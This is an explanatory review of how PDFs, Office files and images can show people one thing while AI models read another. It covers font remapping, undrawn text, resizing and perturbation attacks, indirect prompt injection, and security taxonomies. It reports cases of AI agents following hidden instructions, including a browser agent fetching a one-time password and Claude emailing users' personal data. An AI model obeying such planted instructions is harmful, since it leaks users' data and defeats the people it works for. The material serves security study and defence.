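# Hidden and Misleading Content in Images and Documents: When an AI Model Reads Something Other Than What a Person Sees

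## How a file or image reaches a person and a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept documents and pictures as well as typed questions. According to a figure cited in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), 40% of US workers who use chatbots on the job have had them summarise documents.

A person who opens a file sees the *human view*, which is what ordinary software displays by default. The language model inside the assistant receives the *model input*, which is the text or image data left after other software converts the file. The two usually agree well enough for the task, but an attacker can make them differ so that a page that looks normal to a person gives the model a false figure or an instruction. A difference that changes the model's answer or action is a *view mismatch*.

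### One invoice, two paths

Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice as a PDF, and a clerk opens it. The PDF viewer follows a list of drawing commands in the file. Each command puts characters at a position on the page in a particular font, and the font holds the shape, or glyph, for each character. Drawing a file as a visible page is called *rendering*. The clerk sees a supplier's name, an amount and a bank account number.

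The clerk then uploads the same PDF to an assistant and asks whether the amount matches the purchase order. A program called an extractor may pull out the text without drawing the page, a process called *extraction*. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes how this works for PDFs. The file stores text as character codes, and the extractor looks up each code in a table that the file itself can supply. If the table is missing, the extractor tries to work out the letter from the name of the glyph, and if that fails, it uses the code unchanged. None of these steps checks the shape on the page. The format's designers had good reasons for a separate text route, since it lets people search a document, copy from it and use screen readers. But the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree, and it was written before people gave PDFs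 to language models.

If the supplier had sent a Word or Excel file, extracting the text would have involved more choices. Li lists them: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text that the document lays out in two dimensions. Accountants often present figures in thousands, so an Excel cell can store 1,000,000 and show $1,000. Several common extractors pass on the stored number.

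Software then splits the extracted text into *tokens*, short runs of characters that the model handles as single units. A token is often a word or part of a word. According to Anthropic's developer guide *PDF support*, a typical page contains 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens. By this stage, most information about the words' colour, size and position has been lost.

### When the model gets a picture

A scanned invoice may contain only a photograph of paper, with no character codes. One remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), in which software identifies the letter shapes in a picture and outputs them as text. Many applications use OCR only as a fallback. For example, the system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) tries ordinary extraction first and uses OCR only if that fails or yields fewer than 50 characters a page. The extraction method therefore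 depends on the file the sender made.

The other remedy is to give the picture to a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. The picture still goes through several changes before it reaches the model.

The first is resizing. Anthropic's *Vision* guide explains that Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each counting as one visual token, and that every model limits how many it accepts. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an example that fits the invoice. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels and needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. Older Claude models accept at most 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels and adds blank space at the bottom to complete the last row of patches. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 patches, so the scan is not resized for them.

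OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions of all but very large images. The "low" setting shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave the invoice about 362 pixels wide. At that size, small print that the clerk reads easily could be too blurred for the model to read.

After the image is resized, a part of the model called the *vision encoder* converts the patches into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent what each area looks like. The details vary between models. Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, averages each block of three by three neighbouring patches into one embedding, according to Google's *Vision understanding*, so a budget of 280 visual tokens covers up to 2,520 patches. The language model then processes these embeddings together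 with the tokens of the user's question. It infers the words on the invoice from the embeddings, without needing them spelled out as characters, much as it infers that a photograph contains a dog.

Some parts of an image file never reach the model. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models receive an image's metadata, such as the date or place a camera records. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated GIF, while a person sees the whole animation.

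### Which path a service takes

The large services often use both paths at once. OpenAI's *File inputs* states that vision-capable models receive the extracted text of a PDF and an image of each page. For Word and PowerPoint files they receive only text, without embedded pictures or charts, and for spreadsheets they receive up to 1,000 rows per sheet plus a summary generated by another model. Anthropic also sends both text and page images for PDFs. Gemini has long worked from page images, and Google's *Document understanding* states that from Gemini 3 onwards the model also receives the PDF's embedded text. Gemini receives other file types as plain text. A model with both versions of the invoice can, in principle, notice a conflict between them, but it can also rely on the wrong one.

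The same model can receive a file by different paths. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, one of the programming interfaces passes on only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. Liu and Ming found that on a commercial chat website, text present only in the extracted version of a PDF was absent for short PDFs but appeared for longer ones, which suggests that the site used a different method for longer files.

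Developers have a financial reason to prefer text extraction, especially if they process millions of invoices. Li estimates that extraction is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision-language model read it. Anthropic's figures for Bedrock, which count only tokens, show a narrower gap. A three-page PDF takes roughly 1,000 tokens with text extraction and 7,000 with page images.

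### Who controls what

Four parties matter in these attacks. Two of them are the *operator*, the company or developer that builds the application around the model, and the *reviewer*, whoever inspects the content before or after the assistant uses it.

| Party | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The content and structure of the file, image or web page | The file, but usually not the conversion software or the operator's instructions |
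| User | The request, and the choice of what to upload | The human view (on opening the file) and the assistant's answer |
| Reviewer | Approval of the file or of the result | The human view, and sometimes the answer |
| Operator | The model, the conversion settings, the standing instructions and the tools | Whatever the application records, which may include the extracted text |

Both Liu and Ming and Li assume an attacker who can only write the file and cannot alter the model or the clerk's question. Assistants do not ordinarily display the extracted text beside the page, so the clerk usually cannot compare the two. Even an operator may not know exactly what happens to an upload, because the makers of chat assistants do not document their extraction step.

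If the user is also the reviewer, they have some chance of noticing that the answer does not fit the page. Li considers the risk greatest when they are different people. Recruitment already works this way in some firms, where applicants hide text in résumés that only the screening software reads. In the invoice example, the clerk might approve the page by eye while a colleague in payments acts on the assistant's summary.

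### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and success rates

*Prompt injection* means putting instructions in content that a model processes, to divert the model from what its user or operator asked. It is *indirect* when a third party put the instructions there, as a dishonest supplier might in an invoice.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse under its safety training or policy. A typical one disguises a harmful request, for instance by putting it into code or adding a string of characters at the end.

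Not every view mismatch involves either of these, since a false total on an invoice gives no orders and asks for nothing forbidden.

Researchers usually report their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Whether an attempt succeeded may be judged by a person, a simple search for certain words or a second model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between these rates are unsound. They mainly study jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to attacks that use hidden or misleading content.

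An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries count as one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In one published comparison, a team reported 89% for its own jailbreak, using 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a rival, using only one. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on adult dating apps.

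Judges make mistakes as well, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a study can expect to measure is then

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Two systems can both fail in exactly half of all attempts and still have different measured failure rates. If *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the first system, its measured rate is 46%, while values of 0.90 and 0.30 for the second give 60%. The first system looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

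Studies of misleading files also define the attacker's goal differently, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Li counts an attack as successful when the assistant's answer adopts the attacker's version of the document without mentioning any discrepancy. A prompt-injection study may count only cases where the model carried out a planted command, which is often harder to achieve. A 60% success rate in the first kind of study and a 30% rate in the second do not show that the first attack is twice as effective.

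### Agents and tool calls

An *agent* is an assistant that can act through tools, for example by sending email or clicking on a screen. The model writes a *tool call*, a short structured request such as "click this link" or "type this text into field 39", and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a cycle in which the developer sends a task, the model returns one or more actions, and the software performs them and sends back a new picture of the screen. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions.

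Suppose the invoice links to the supplier's payment page. An agent that opens the link may receive a screenshot, which is close to what a person sees. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for computer-using agents, uses screenshots as its main format for that reason. The agent may instead receive the page's underlying code, which can be very long. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) gives the example of a single box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines. Many developers therefore use the *accessibility tree*, a compact outline that browsers already produce for screen readers. It represents the same box in two entries. In a sample from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the outline is a plain list of links, buttons and text boxes, each with a reference number for the model to use in its next tool call. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, shows one wiki home page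 in all three forms, and only the screenshot resembles what a visitor sees.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that the text formats can contain content a person would have to scroll to find. They can also omit which elements lie on top of others, so an agent may click a button behind an open dialog box. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, ended up combining the outline with occasional screenshots.

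A mismatch can do more harm when the model has tools. If an assistant only summarises the invoice and reports the wrong amount, somebody may still check the summary against the page before any money moves. An agent with access to the bank account can make the payment first. Researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated the danger with Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. They put instructions on a web page where no visitor would see them, and when a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet went into the user's email and fetched a one-time password. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* guide warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Vardanyan considers even a 1% rate of such failures unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's banking and email.

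## What counts as a mismatch, and how attacks are classified

A person and a model almost never receive exactly the same content from a file. Text extracted from an invoice, for example, lacks the supplier's logo and the colour of the headings, but the amount due is the same. Such differences do not count as view mismatches because they do not change the model's answer or action. Whether a file contains a mismatch therefore depends on the task as well as the file.

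### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming turn this idea into two conditions. For a document *D*, *V*(*D*) is the set of claims a person can see on the page, and *X*ₑ(*D*) is the set of claims in the text that an extractor *e* produces. A claim is *material* if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the answer to the user's question or the facts in a summary. The extraction is *sound* if *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it. It is *complete* if *X*ₑ(*D*) includes every claim in *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

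Suppose a contract requires the client to pay each invoice within 60 days, but a footnote makes the first invoice due on signing. The client asks an assistant when the payments are due. The extracted text could differ from the page in several ways.

| Difference in the extracted text | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives 10 days instead of 60 | No | No |
| It adds a sentence, not shown on the page, that lets the supplier demand payment at any time | No | Yes |
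| It leaves out the footnote | Yes | No |
| It leaves out the supplier's logo | Yes | Yes |

Replacing the payment term breaks both conditions, because the model receives a false term and doesn't receive the true one. If only the footnote is missing from what the model receives, the rest agrees with the page, but the model's answer about the first invoice will be wrong. If the client had only asked who signed the contract, none of these differences would matter. An agent told to "deal with this contract" has a much broader task, so almost any term could be material.

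The conditions compare claims, and comparing only words can miss a failure. Li built a slide from three text boxes that a person reads as "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor covers the client's losses. Some extractors return the boxes in reverse order, which makes the client responsible for the contractor's losses. The extracted text contains exactly the words on the slide, but it is neither sound nor complete.

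Liu and Ming apply the same conditions to the model's answer. Like Li, they do not count an attack as successful if the assistant only warns the user about the hidden text. An assistant can also receive the correct text and still get the date wrong, which is an ordinary error, not a mismatch. To distinguish the two, a researcher can change only the extracted text while keeping the model and question fixed. Li did this, and Liu and Ming ran a similar control with the manipulation removed from their files. In 1,260 control runs, no model produced the attacker's claim.

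### What an attacker needs

An extraction can be unsound or incomplete without anyone having planned it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, start from the attacker's side. They study images with changes so slight that a person sees an ordinary picture while the model perceives something else. For them, an attack succeeds only if it meets two conditions at once:

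- The *behavioural goal* is that the model's response serves the attacker's purpose.
- The *observer constraint* is that some outside observer cannot tell the exchange, including the model's answer, from a reference the attacker has chosen. The reference is usually an ordinary, harmless exchange.

In the contract example, a supplier who wants early payment achieves the behavioural goal if the assistant tells the payments department to pay within 10 days. The supplier meets the observer constraint if the clerk who checks the contract and the answer finds nothing odd. The attack fails if the clerk notices that the answer says "10 days", as may well happen when the clerk has just read "60 days" on the page. Li's standard is less strict on this point because it does not require the attack to fool someone who compares the answer with the page.

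The observer may be someone other than the user. If a seller alters a product photo so that a shopping assistant recommends the product, the observer may be an auditor who inspects the photo later. The photo has to look ordinary enough for the seller to deny altering it.

An attack must usually keep the observer from noticing anything wrong, but not always. Someone who wants to get a violent picture past an AI moderator needs other people to recognise the violence and only the model to miss it. In every case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model and the observer take the same image to show different things.

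The soundness and completeness conditions can show that the views differ in a way that matters, whatever the cause. The behavioural goal and the observer constraint distinguish a deliberate, concealed attack from an accident or an open attempt at manipulation.

### Hard cases

Authors often give a picture *alt text*, a written description that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind reader. Office programs do not show this text in their default view, so Li classes it as invisible, along with the speaker notes in a presentation. For a blind reader, however, the description is the human view of the picture. Li allows for this by defining visibility by what the default view shows, not as a property of the text itself.

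Most alt text is honest and does not change the answer. For example, when the US standards agency NIST corrected the PDF of a report in April 2025, it improved the figures' alt text, a change sighted readers would not see on the page. But one of Li's test documents has a mismatch because the alt text of a drawing contains a false claim that a vendor has approval.

Honest alt text can also improve an answer, for instance by giving the exact values behind a bar chart. Read literally, the definition counts this as a mismatch too. Liu and Ming sensibly allow the page and the extracted text to differ, but they want the operator's system to decide which differences are legitimate and to block any others that nobody has checked.

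A *visible footnote that nobody reads* is part of the human view, which depends on what the software displays, not on how carefully someone reads. If the model uses the footnote, its answer may surprise the user, but there is no mismatch. There is a mismatch if the extractor drops the footnote, even if the user would have skipped it too. The exception is text that the software displays but no one can read, which is not part of the human view. Li tested an example half a point high, about a twentieth of the size of ordinary print. Very pale or merely small text is harder to classify, and a researcher has to decide what an ordinary reader could make out.

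Many email programs hide the earlier messages in a thread behind a button. Under the default-view rule, these messages are outside the human view, like hidden rows in a spreadsheet. Strictly speaking, this is a mismatch, because an assistant that reads the whole thread may give a different answer from one that reads only the visible message. It is usually legitimate, since a user who asks for a summary of the thread wants the older messages included. But a sender can put a forged "earlier message" in the hidden part. The assistant may then report an agreement that never happened, and a user who does not expand the thread will not see where the claim came from.

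Now suppose the contract is a scan, and optical character recognition misreads 60 days as 80. The extraction is unsound and incomplete, and the client may pay late. This is a mismatch but not an attack, because nobody intended it. Similar errors can occur without a scan. LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists, often produces PDFs whose fonts lack a reliable table for turning character codes into letters, so extractors must guess. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged font problems in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. They inspected 30 of the flagged cases, and all were harmless. A suspicious structure is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a dishonest supplier could pass off a deliberate mismatch as a software error.

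The last difficulty is that *two programs can display the same file differently*. Li gives the example of a Word document with the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box containing the word "not". One program may place the box between "is" and "valid", while another puts it elsewhere. Li therefore defines the human view relative to a particular application. If the clerk and a manager open the contract in different programs, there are two human views, and the model's input may agree with only one of them. In an approval process, the approver's view is the one that matters. Liu and Ming avoided the problem in their experiments by keeping a test file only if the attacker's claim was invisible in all ten programs they used to display it.

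### Two ways to sort attacks

Attacks differ in where the two views part and in what the difference carries. The views can part at five points:

- *Extraction*: software pulls out text that does not match the drawn page.
- *Characters*: the text contains characters that a screen does not show. Trend Micro, a security company, describes attacks that use special characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. People cannot see these characters, but models may still interpret them.
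- *Resizing*: the picture changes when a service shrinks it. As TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* reports, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits made images whose hidden instructions became legible only after this step.
- *Encoding*: the vision encoder represents the picture as something a person would not see in it. Zhang and colleagues achieve this with a *perturbation*, a small computed change to the image.
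- *Human attention*: the person and the model receive the same content, but the person overlooks part of it.

The difference between what the model reads and what a person sees can be an instruction, a false fact, an omission or a *changed percept*, where the model takes an image to show something else. An investigator can usually find a false fact as text or a number somewhere in the content. A changed percept may involve no such text, as when the model recognises a picture of one person as someone else.

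| Where the views part | Instruction | False fact | Omission | Changed percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A command in text the page does not show | A 10-day payment term where the page shows 60 | A visible footnote that the extractor drops | – |
| Characters | A command in invisible characters | An invisible sentence claiming that a vendor has approval | A name broken up by invisible characters, so that a search misses it | – |
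| Resizing | A command that appears when the image shrinks | An amount that changes when the image shrinks | Small print that becomes illegible | A different picture after shrinking |
| Encoding | A perturbation that affects the model as a command would | A perturbed amount that the model misreads | An object that the model fails to register | One person recognised as another |
| Human attention | A command in small print | A false figure deep in an appendix | – | – |

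The cells show what each combination would look like, and not all of them are published attacks. The last row does not meet the strict definition of a view mismatch, since the page displays everything the model receives. It is included because the result for the reviewer can be the same.

Some attacks involve more than one step. In one of Li's documents, a hidden "un" comes directly before the visible word "authorized", and the extractor joins them into "unauthorized". This attack belongs under extraction because what the model reads first differs from what a person sees at the step where the extractor includes the hidden letters. The attack gives the model a false fact.

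The two properties are largely independent. Liu and Ming put only harmless false claims in their test files, but they point out that the same techniques could deliver malicious instructions. The distinction also affects which defences work. Giving the model a picture of each page removes text that exists only in the extraction, but it doesn't protect against a perturbed photograph. A filter that looks for commands won't catch a false payment term.

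*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) uses a different grid for instructions hidden in PDFs. One axis is the layer of processing where the attack takes place (pipeline, parser, layout or content), and the other is how the attacker hides the instruction (by formatting, by position, by encoding or not at all). The grid separates white text from text beyond the edge of the page, which helps someone inspecting the structure of a PDF. But it covers only instructions, so it has no place for the false payment term. It also uses "encoding" to mean disguised characters, not the work of a vision encoder.

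### How the standard security lists divide the field

Companies are more likely to record these attacks under a scheme from OWASP, MITRE or NIST. All three schemes cover a wider range of threats, and none is organised around the difference between what a person sees and what a model reads.

OWASP is an open community of security specialists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks in software built on language models, and the current edition came out in August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and misinformation seventh.

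HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to the list, says that prompt injection covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not be visible to a person or readable by one. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* adds that it can arrive in an image or an audio track. The category therefore covers every kind of planted instruction, hidden or visible, regardless of where the model's reading diverges from what a person sees. OWASP lists the damage an agent can do after an injection separately, under excessive agency.

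False facts are harder to classify. On a broad reading, a false payment term is also an input that alters the model's behaviour. The resulting output fits the misinformation category, which covers wrong output that is credible enough for someone to act on. A dropped footnote fits only the misinformation category, since the attacker has added nothing.

The misinformation category also combines two faults, since a model may invent a payment term or accurately repeat a false one it received. OWASP based a quarter of its ranking's weighting on real incidents, and 6,639 of those it reviewed had enough detail to classify. According to HackerDNA, misinformation dominated those incidents, but readers cannot tell from the category alone how many of the errors began with a misleading file.

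MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS treats the delivery of an instruction and its concealment separately, while OWASP treats them together. Its *Indirect* entry covers delivery through outside content and mentions that the instructions may be hidden from the user. Concealment has its own entry, *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, with examples including tiny text, text in the background colour, hidden parts of a web page, image pixels and file metadata. Hiding instructions in metadata works only if the service passes the metadata to the model.

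The concealment entry covers both hiding something from a person and hiding it from a security filter. An instruction in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, may get past a filter even though a person can see the string on the page. The entry also covers concealed "retrieval content", material that an application looks up for the model, so a hidden false fact can fit there. A dropped footnote or a slide that an extractor reads in the wrong order does not fit the entry, because the person can see every word.

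MITRE's ATLAS also has an entry, *LLM Response Rendering*, for attacks that hide part of the model's output from the user. The attacker gets the model to include private information in its reply in a form that the user's software does not show. The reply might contain the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the private information built into the address. When the software fetches the image, it sends the information to the attacker.

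NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks on machine learning in general, including data poisoning, breaches of privacy and evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake. According to the OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories make useful distinctions that the other two lists blur, such as whether an attacker corrupts the training data or a file the finished model reads, but none of them records what a person could see.

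NIST also treats predictive systems, such as image classifiers, separately from generative ones, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues don't fit neatly into either category, because they use a method that researchers developed against image classifiers to target generative models, and the harm comes from the text those models write.

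OWASP links its categories to both MITRE's and NIST's, which helps a company translate a report from one scheme to another, but translation cannot recover details that nobody recorded. For example, if the same faulty extractor lets through a hidden command and later a false payment term, the company may log the first as prompt injection and the second as misinformation. It could then install a filter for commands without fixing the extractor.

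## PDF and Office files whose extracted text differs from the visible page

The text extracted from a PDF or Office file can differ from the visible page. A PDF stores the instructions for drawing a character separately from the letter it represents. An Office file stores its text directly, but the program that opens the file determines what to show, where and in what form.

### Why PDF separates drawing from text

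A PDF viewer can draw a page without the Unicode numbers that identify its characters. According to PDF Tools' *Why is the extraction of text from a PDF document such a hassle*, Word files store text in Unicode, whereas a PDF selects each character by a number that is valid only within one font. A font can therefore contain several versions of the same letter. Some programs leave Unicode numbers out of the PDF altogether to make the file smaller.

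*Document Interchange*, a chapter of Adobe's PDF manual, lists search, copying, screen readers and export to other formats as uses for Unicode values. PDF has two optional ways to supply these values. ToUnicode is the font's table for looking up character codes, and ActualText is a label that an author can attach to a stretch of the page to give the text it represents.

ToUnicode and ActualText both have honest uses where the text needs to differ from the shapes. Many fonts draw the letters "fi" as a single joined glyph. Kirkpatrick, writing from Adobe to a web-standards mailing list, explains that ToUnicode can translate this glyph into two letters, so a search for "file" finds the word. ActualText handles harder cases, such as characters that the file draws out of reading order.

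The PDF Association, an industry body, is concerned that when a font's table is missing or wrong, an AI system can receive plausible but incorrect text without any warning. PDF/A-2u, an archiving version of the format, requires every font to have a correct table. Ordinary PDFs don't have to meet that requirement, and a dishonest author can supply a table that is complete but false.

### PDF Mirage

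Researchers exploited this design years before people began uploading PDFs to chatbots. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made "masking fonts", in which the shapes of some characters did not match their codes, so software extracted a different word from the one shown on the page. They tried this on three kinds of service that process PDFs automatically.

Some academic conferences assign papers to reviewers by comparing the words in each submission with those in the reviewers' own publications. Researchers rebuilt the system used by INFOCOM, a networking conference, using 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers. An author who wanted a particular reviewer, perhaps a friend, could use altered fonts so that the paper's key words looked normal on the page but were extracted as that reviewer's key words. A single font was often not enough, because the same underlying letter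 might have to look like an "a" in one word and a "t" in another.

The second target was Turnitin, a plagiarism detector. A student could submit a copied essay that looked normal but whose underlying text was gibberish. Since a similarity score of zero would look suspicious, the team scrambled only part of the text in ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5% and 15%.

Markwood and colleagues submitted masked PDFs to search engines. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo returned them for search terms unrelated to what the pages displayed. Google indexed the files, but the attack failed there. Xiong (2025) later reported in *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* that masked content had been placed in Google's index too. According to Markwood and colleagues, these services avoided optical character recognition because of the computing it required.

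### Four families of PDF gaps

Font remapping is one of 25 "extraction gaps" that Liu and Ming identified. They gave a language model a machine-readable version of the PDF standard, had it suggest places where two programs might treat the same file differently, and tested the suggestions on real software. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 made programs produce different pictures or different text, and 72 of those affected the text. Many of the 72 had the same underlying cause, so the team merged them and kept only the gaps that left the visible page stable. The resulting list is not exhaustive. For 14 of the 25 gaps, the team found no close precedent in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

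A PDF's ToUnicode table and ActualText entries can make the extracted text differ from the visible page. If the ToUnicode table gives "A" for a code whose glyph is an "R", every R drawn with that code is extracted as an "A". ActualText can replace whole words. If the page shows "SAFE" but the ActualText for that word is "FRAUD", extractors that support ActualText return "FRAUD".

Eleven gaps between the extracted text and the visible page come from *undrawn text*, which is text in the file that a person cannot see on the page. A PDF setting can stop the viewer from painting a piece of text, but an extractor that ignores the setting still returns the words. An attacker can also make text transparent, place it outside the page, cover it with a shape or put it in a layer that is switched off. Some of these methods require little skill. The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* demonstrates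 three of them with an ordinary PDF editor.

Extracted text can also differ from the visible page in *reading order*. Suppose a person reads a grid with two columns and three rows across, as A B, C D, E F. If the file lists the whole left column before the right one, some extractors return A C E B D F. When the left column holds names and the right one holds amounts, the model then has to work out which amount belongs to whom.

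The remaining eight exploit *font decoding*, in which an extractor has to guess when a font lacks some of the information it needs. One test file draws "ABC" using glyphs with misleading names. The viewer uses the shapes, but some extractors use the names and return "CAB". In another file, a missing field in the font's description doesn't change the page but causes some extractors to read the codes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Garbled output like this is less useful to an attacker than a false payment term, but it can still make the model answer a question wrongly.

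Only the undrawn-text family uses hidden text. The other 14 gaps leave all the words on the page visible, so a filter that removes invisible text does not stop them.

### Tests on software and commercial services

Liu and Ming made a one-page test file for each gap and ran each file through 16 PDF processing stacks, meaning programs or combinations of programs that handle PDFs. Ten can both display a page and extract its text, and the other six produce only text, usually for language models.

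Every gap affected at least one stack, and no stack was free of gaps. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with nine, while PDFium, an open-source library, had 22. Among the text-only tools, the count ranged from ten for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF. A low count doesn't always mean the program read the page correctly. Acrobat, for example, exported no text from several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming did not count such failures as exposed gaps.

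The researchers used a second set of files to test whether the wrong text changed an assistant's answer. Some files displayed a short news story, such as one about a library reopening, but their extracted text contained a claim that was not on the page. The researchers asked for a summary and checked whether it repeated the claim. Other files displayed a short fact, such as the review code LARK-27, which an extractor might return as LARK-27XQ9. For these, they asked for the code.

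They sent these files to seven commercial services in March 2026, making ten separate requests for each combination of gap, task and service. All seven services were vulnerable, to between 12 and 21 gaps each. The control runs covered all 36 combinations of gap and task five times on every service, and none of these 1,260 runs produced the attacker's answer.

A gap counted as exposed if an attack using it worked even once in ten requests. This threshold is low, but of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service in which an attack worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. A weakness of the question-answering test is that its prompt told the model to return only the exact answer, so a model that noticed a conflict could not mention it without disobeying the prompt.

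### Why the conversion software matters more than the model's name

Liu and Ming also tested the web chat version of each service. The table gives the number of gaps exposed, out of 25, through the vendor's programming interface (API) and through its website. The Qwen row compares two different models, Qwen-Long and Qwen 3.5.

| Model or service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
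| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed four more gaps on the website than through the API. Through the API, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all exposed the same 15 gaps, although Opus 4.7 is much more capable than Haiku 4.5. If the model itself were the main cause, Sonnet's results should have been about the same in both places, and the more capable models should have done better. Anthropic probably converts PDFs in the same way for all three models when they are used through the API.

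GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft Azure. Three of the four gaps that didn't appear on Azure involved text that was off the page, extremely small or squashed flat, which Azure's software seems to remove or correct. OpenAI's next version, GPT-5.5, no longer exposed those three gaps, but both services still let through false ToUnicode tables.

Only Gemini's website seems to convert long PDFs differently from short ones. Its score of zero was for one-page files. When Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the attack page, the site still exposed no gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. It gave the user no sign of the change.

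The problem also occurs when people run models on their own computers. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing this, passed the false text to the model for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, because they count what reached the model's input, while the table counts what models answered. False ActualText labels had no effect in either program because their extractors do not support ActualText.

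Sending a model an image of the page along with the extracted text does not necessarily protect it from misleading text either. OpenAI and Anthropic now send both. If they already did so in March, GPT-5.4 and Claude repeated claims that did not appear in the images they received.

Users cannot always rely on what a service shows them about how it converts a file. In one case, Kimi's website listed a PDF library among its working steps, but its final answer did not match that library's output. Liu and Ming built an indirect test by combining four gaps in a four-page file that produces a different set of text strings in each of the 16 stacks. An auditor can use the result to infer what kind of software a service runs, but not the exact version, because of wrappers and updates. An attacker could do the same before choosing which gap to exploit.

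### Fonts that carry instructions or conceal them

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used remapped fonts to deliver instructions instead of false claims. They modified TrueType fonts, in which the computer finds a character's glyph by adding an offset to the character's code. Changing the offset makes the code display as a different character, so the extracted text can contain an instruction while the page shows something harmless. None of the 60 antivirus programs they tried detected the altered fonts.

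The first experiment tested whether models would pass on hidden commercial or political messages. Models did so in 70% of commercial and 63% of political trials with PDFs, compared with 47% and 20% with web pages. A single copy of the instruction succeeded only 10% of the time, while many copies raised the rate to as much as 50%. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable of the six models, but all six are now far out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

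In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had permission to send email from the user's Gmail account, and the chat history contained personal information. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document told the model to email that information to the attacker. When the instruction was plainly worded and the chat contained no earlier emails, the model sent names in 50% of trials and phone numbers in 43%, but never sent Social Security or credit card numbers. When the instruction resembled a routine request, the model sent Social Security numbers in 20% of trials and credit card numbers in 30%.

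In Xiong and colleagues' statistical analysis, only the sensitivity of the information had a statistically significant effect. The effects of wording (p = 0.76) and earlier legitimate emails (p = 0.18) could easily have been due to chance, so the analysis does not support their conclusion that wording was decisive.

Font remapping still seems to affect newer systems. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested remapped PDFs on six AI platforms and found that most of the platforms that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used optical character recognition did not.

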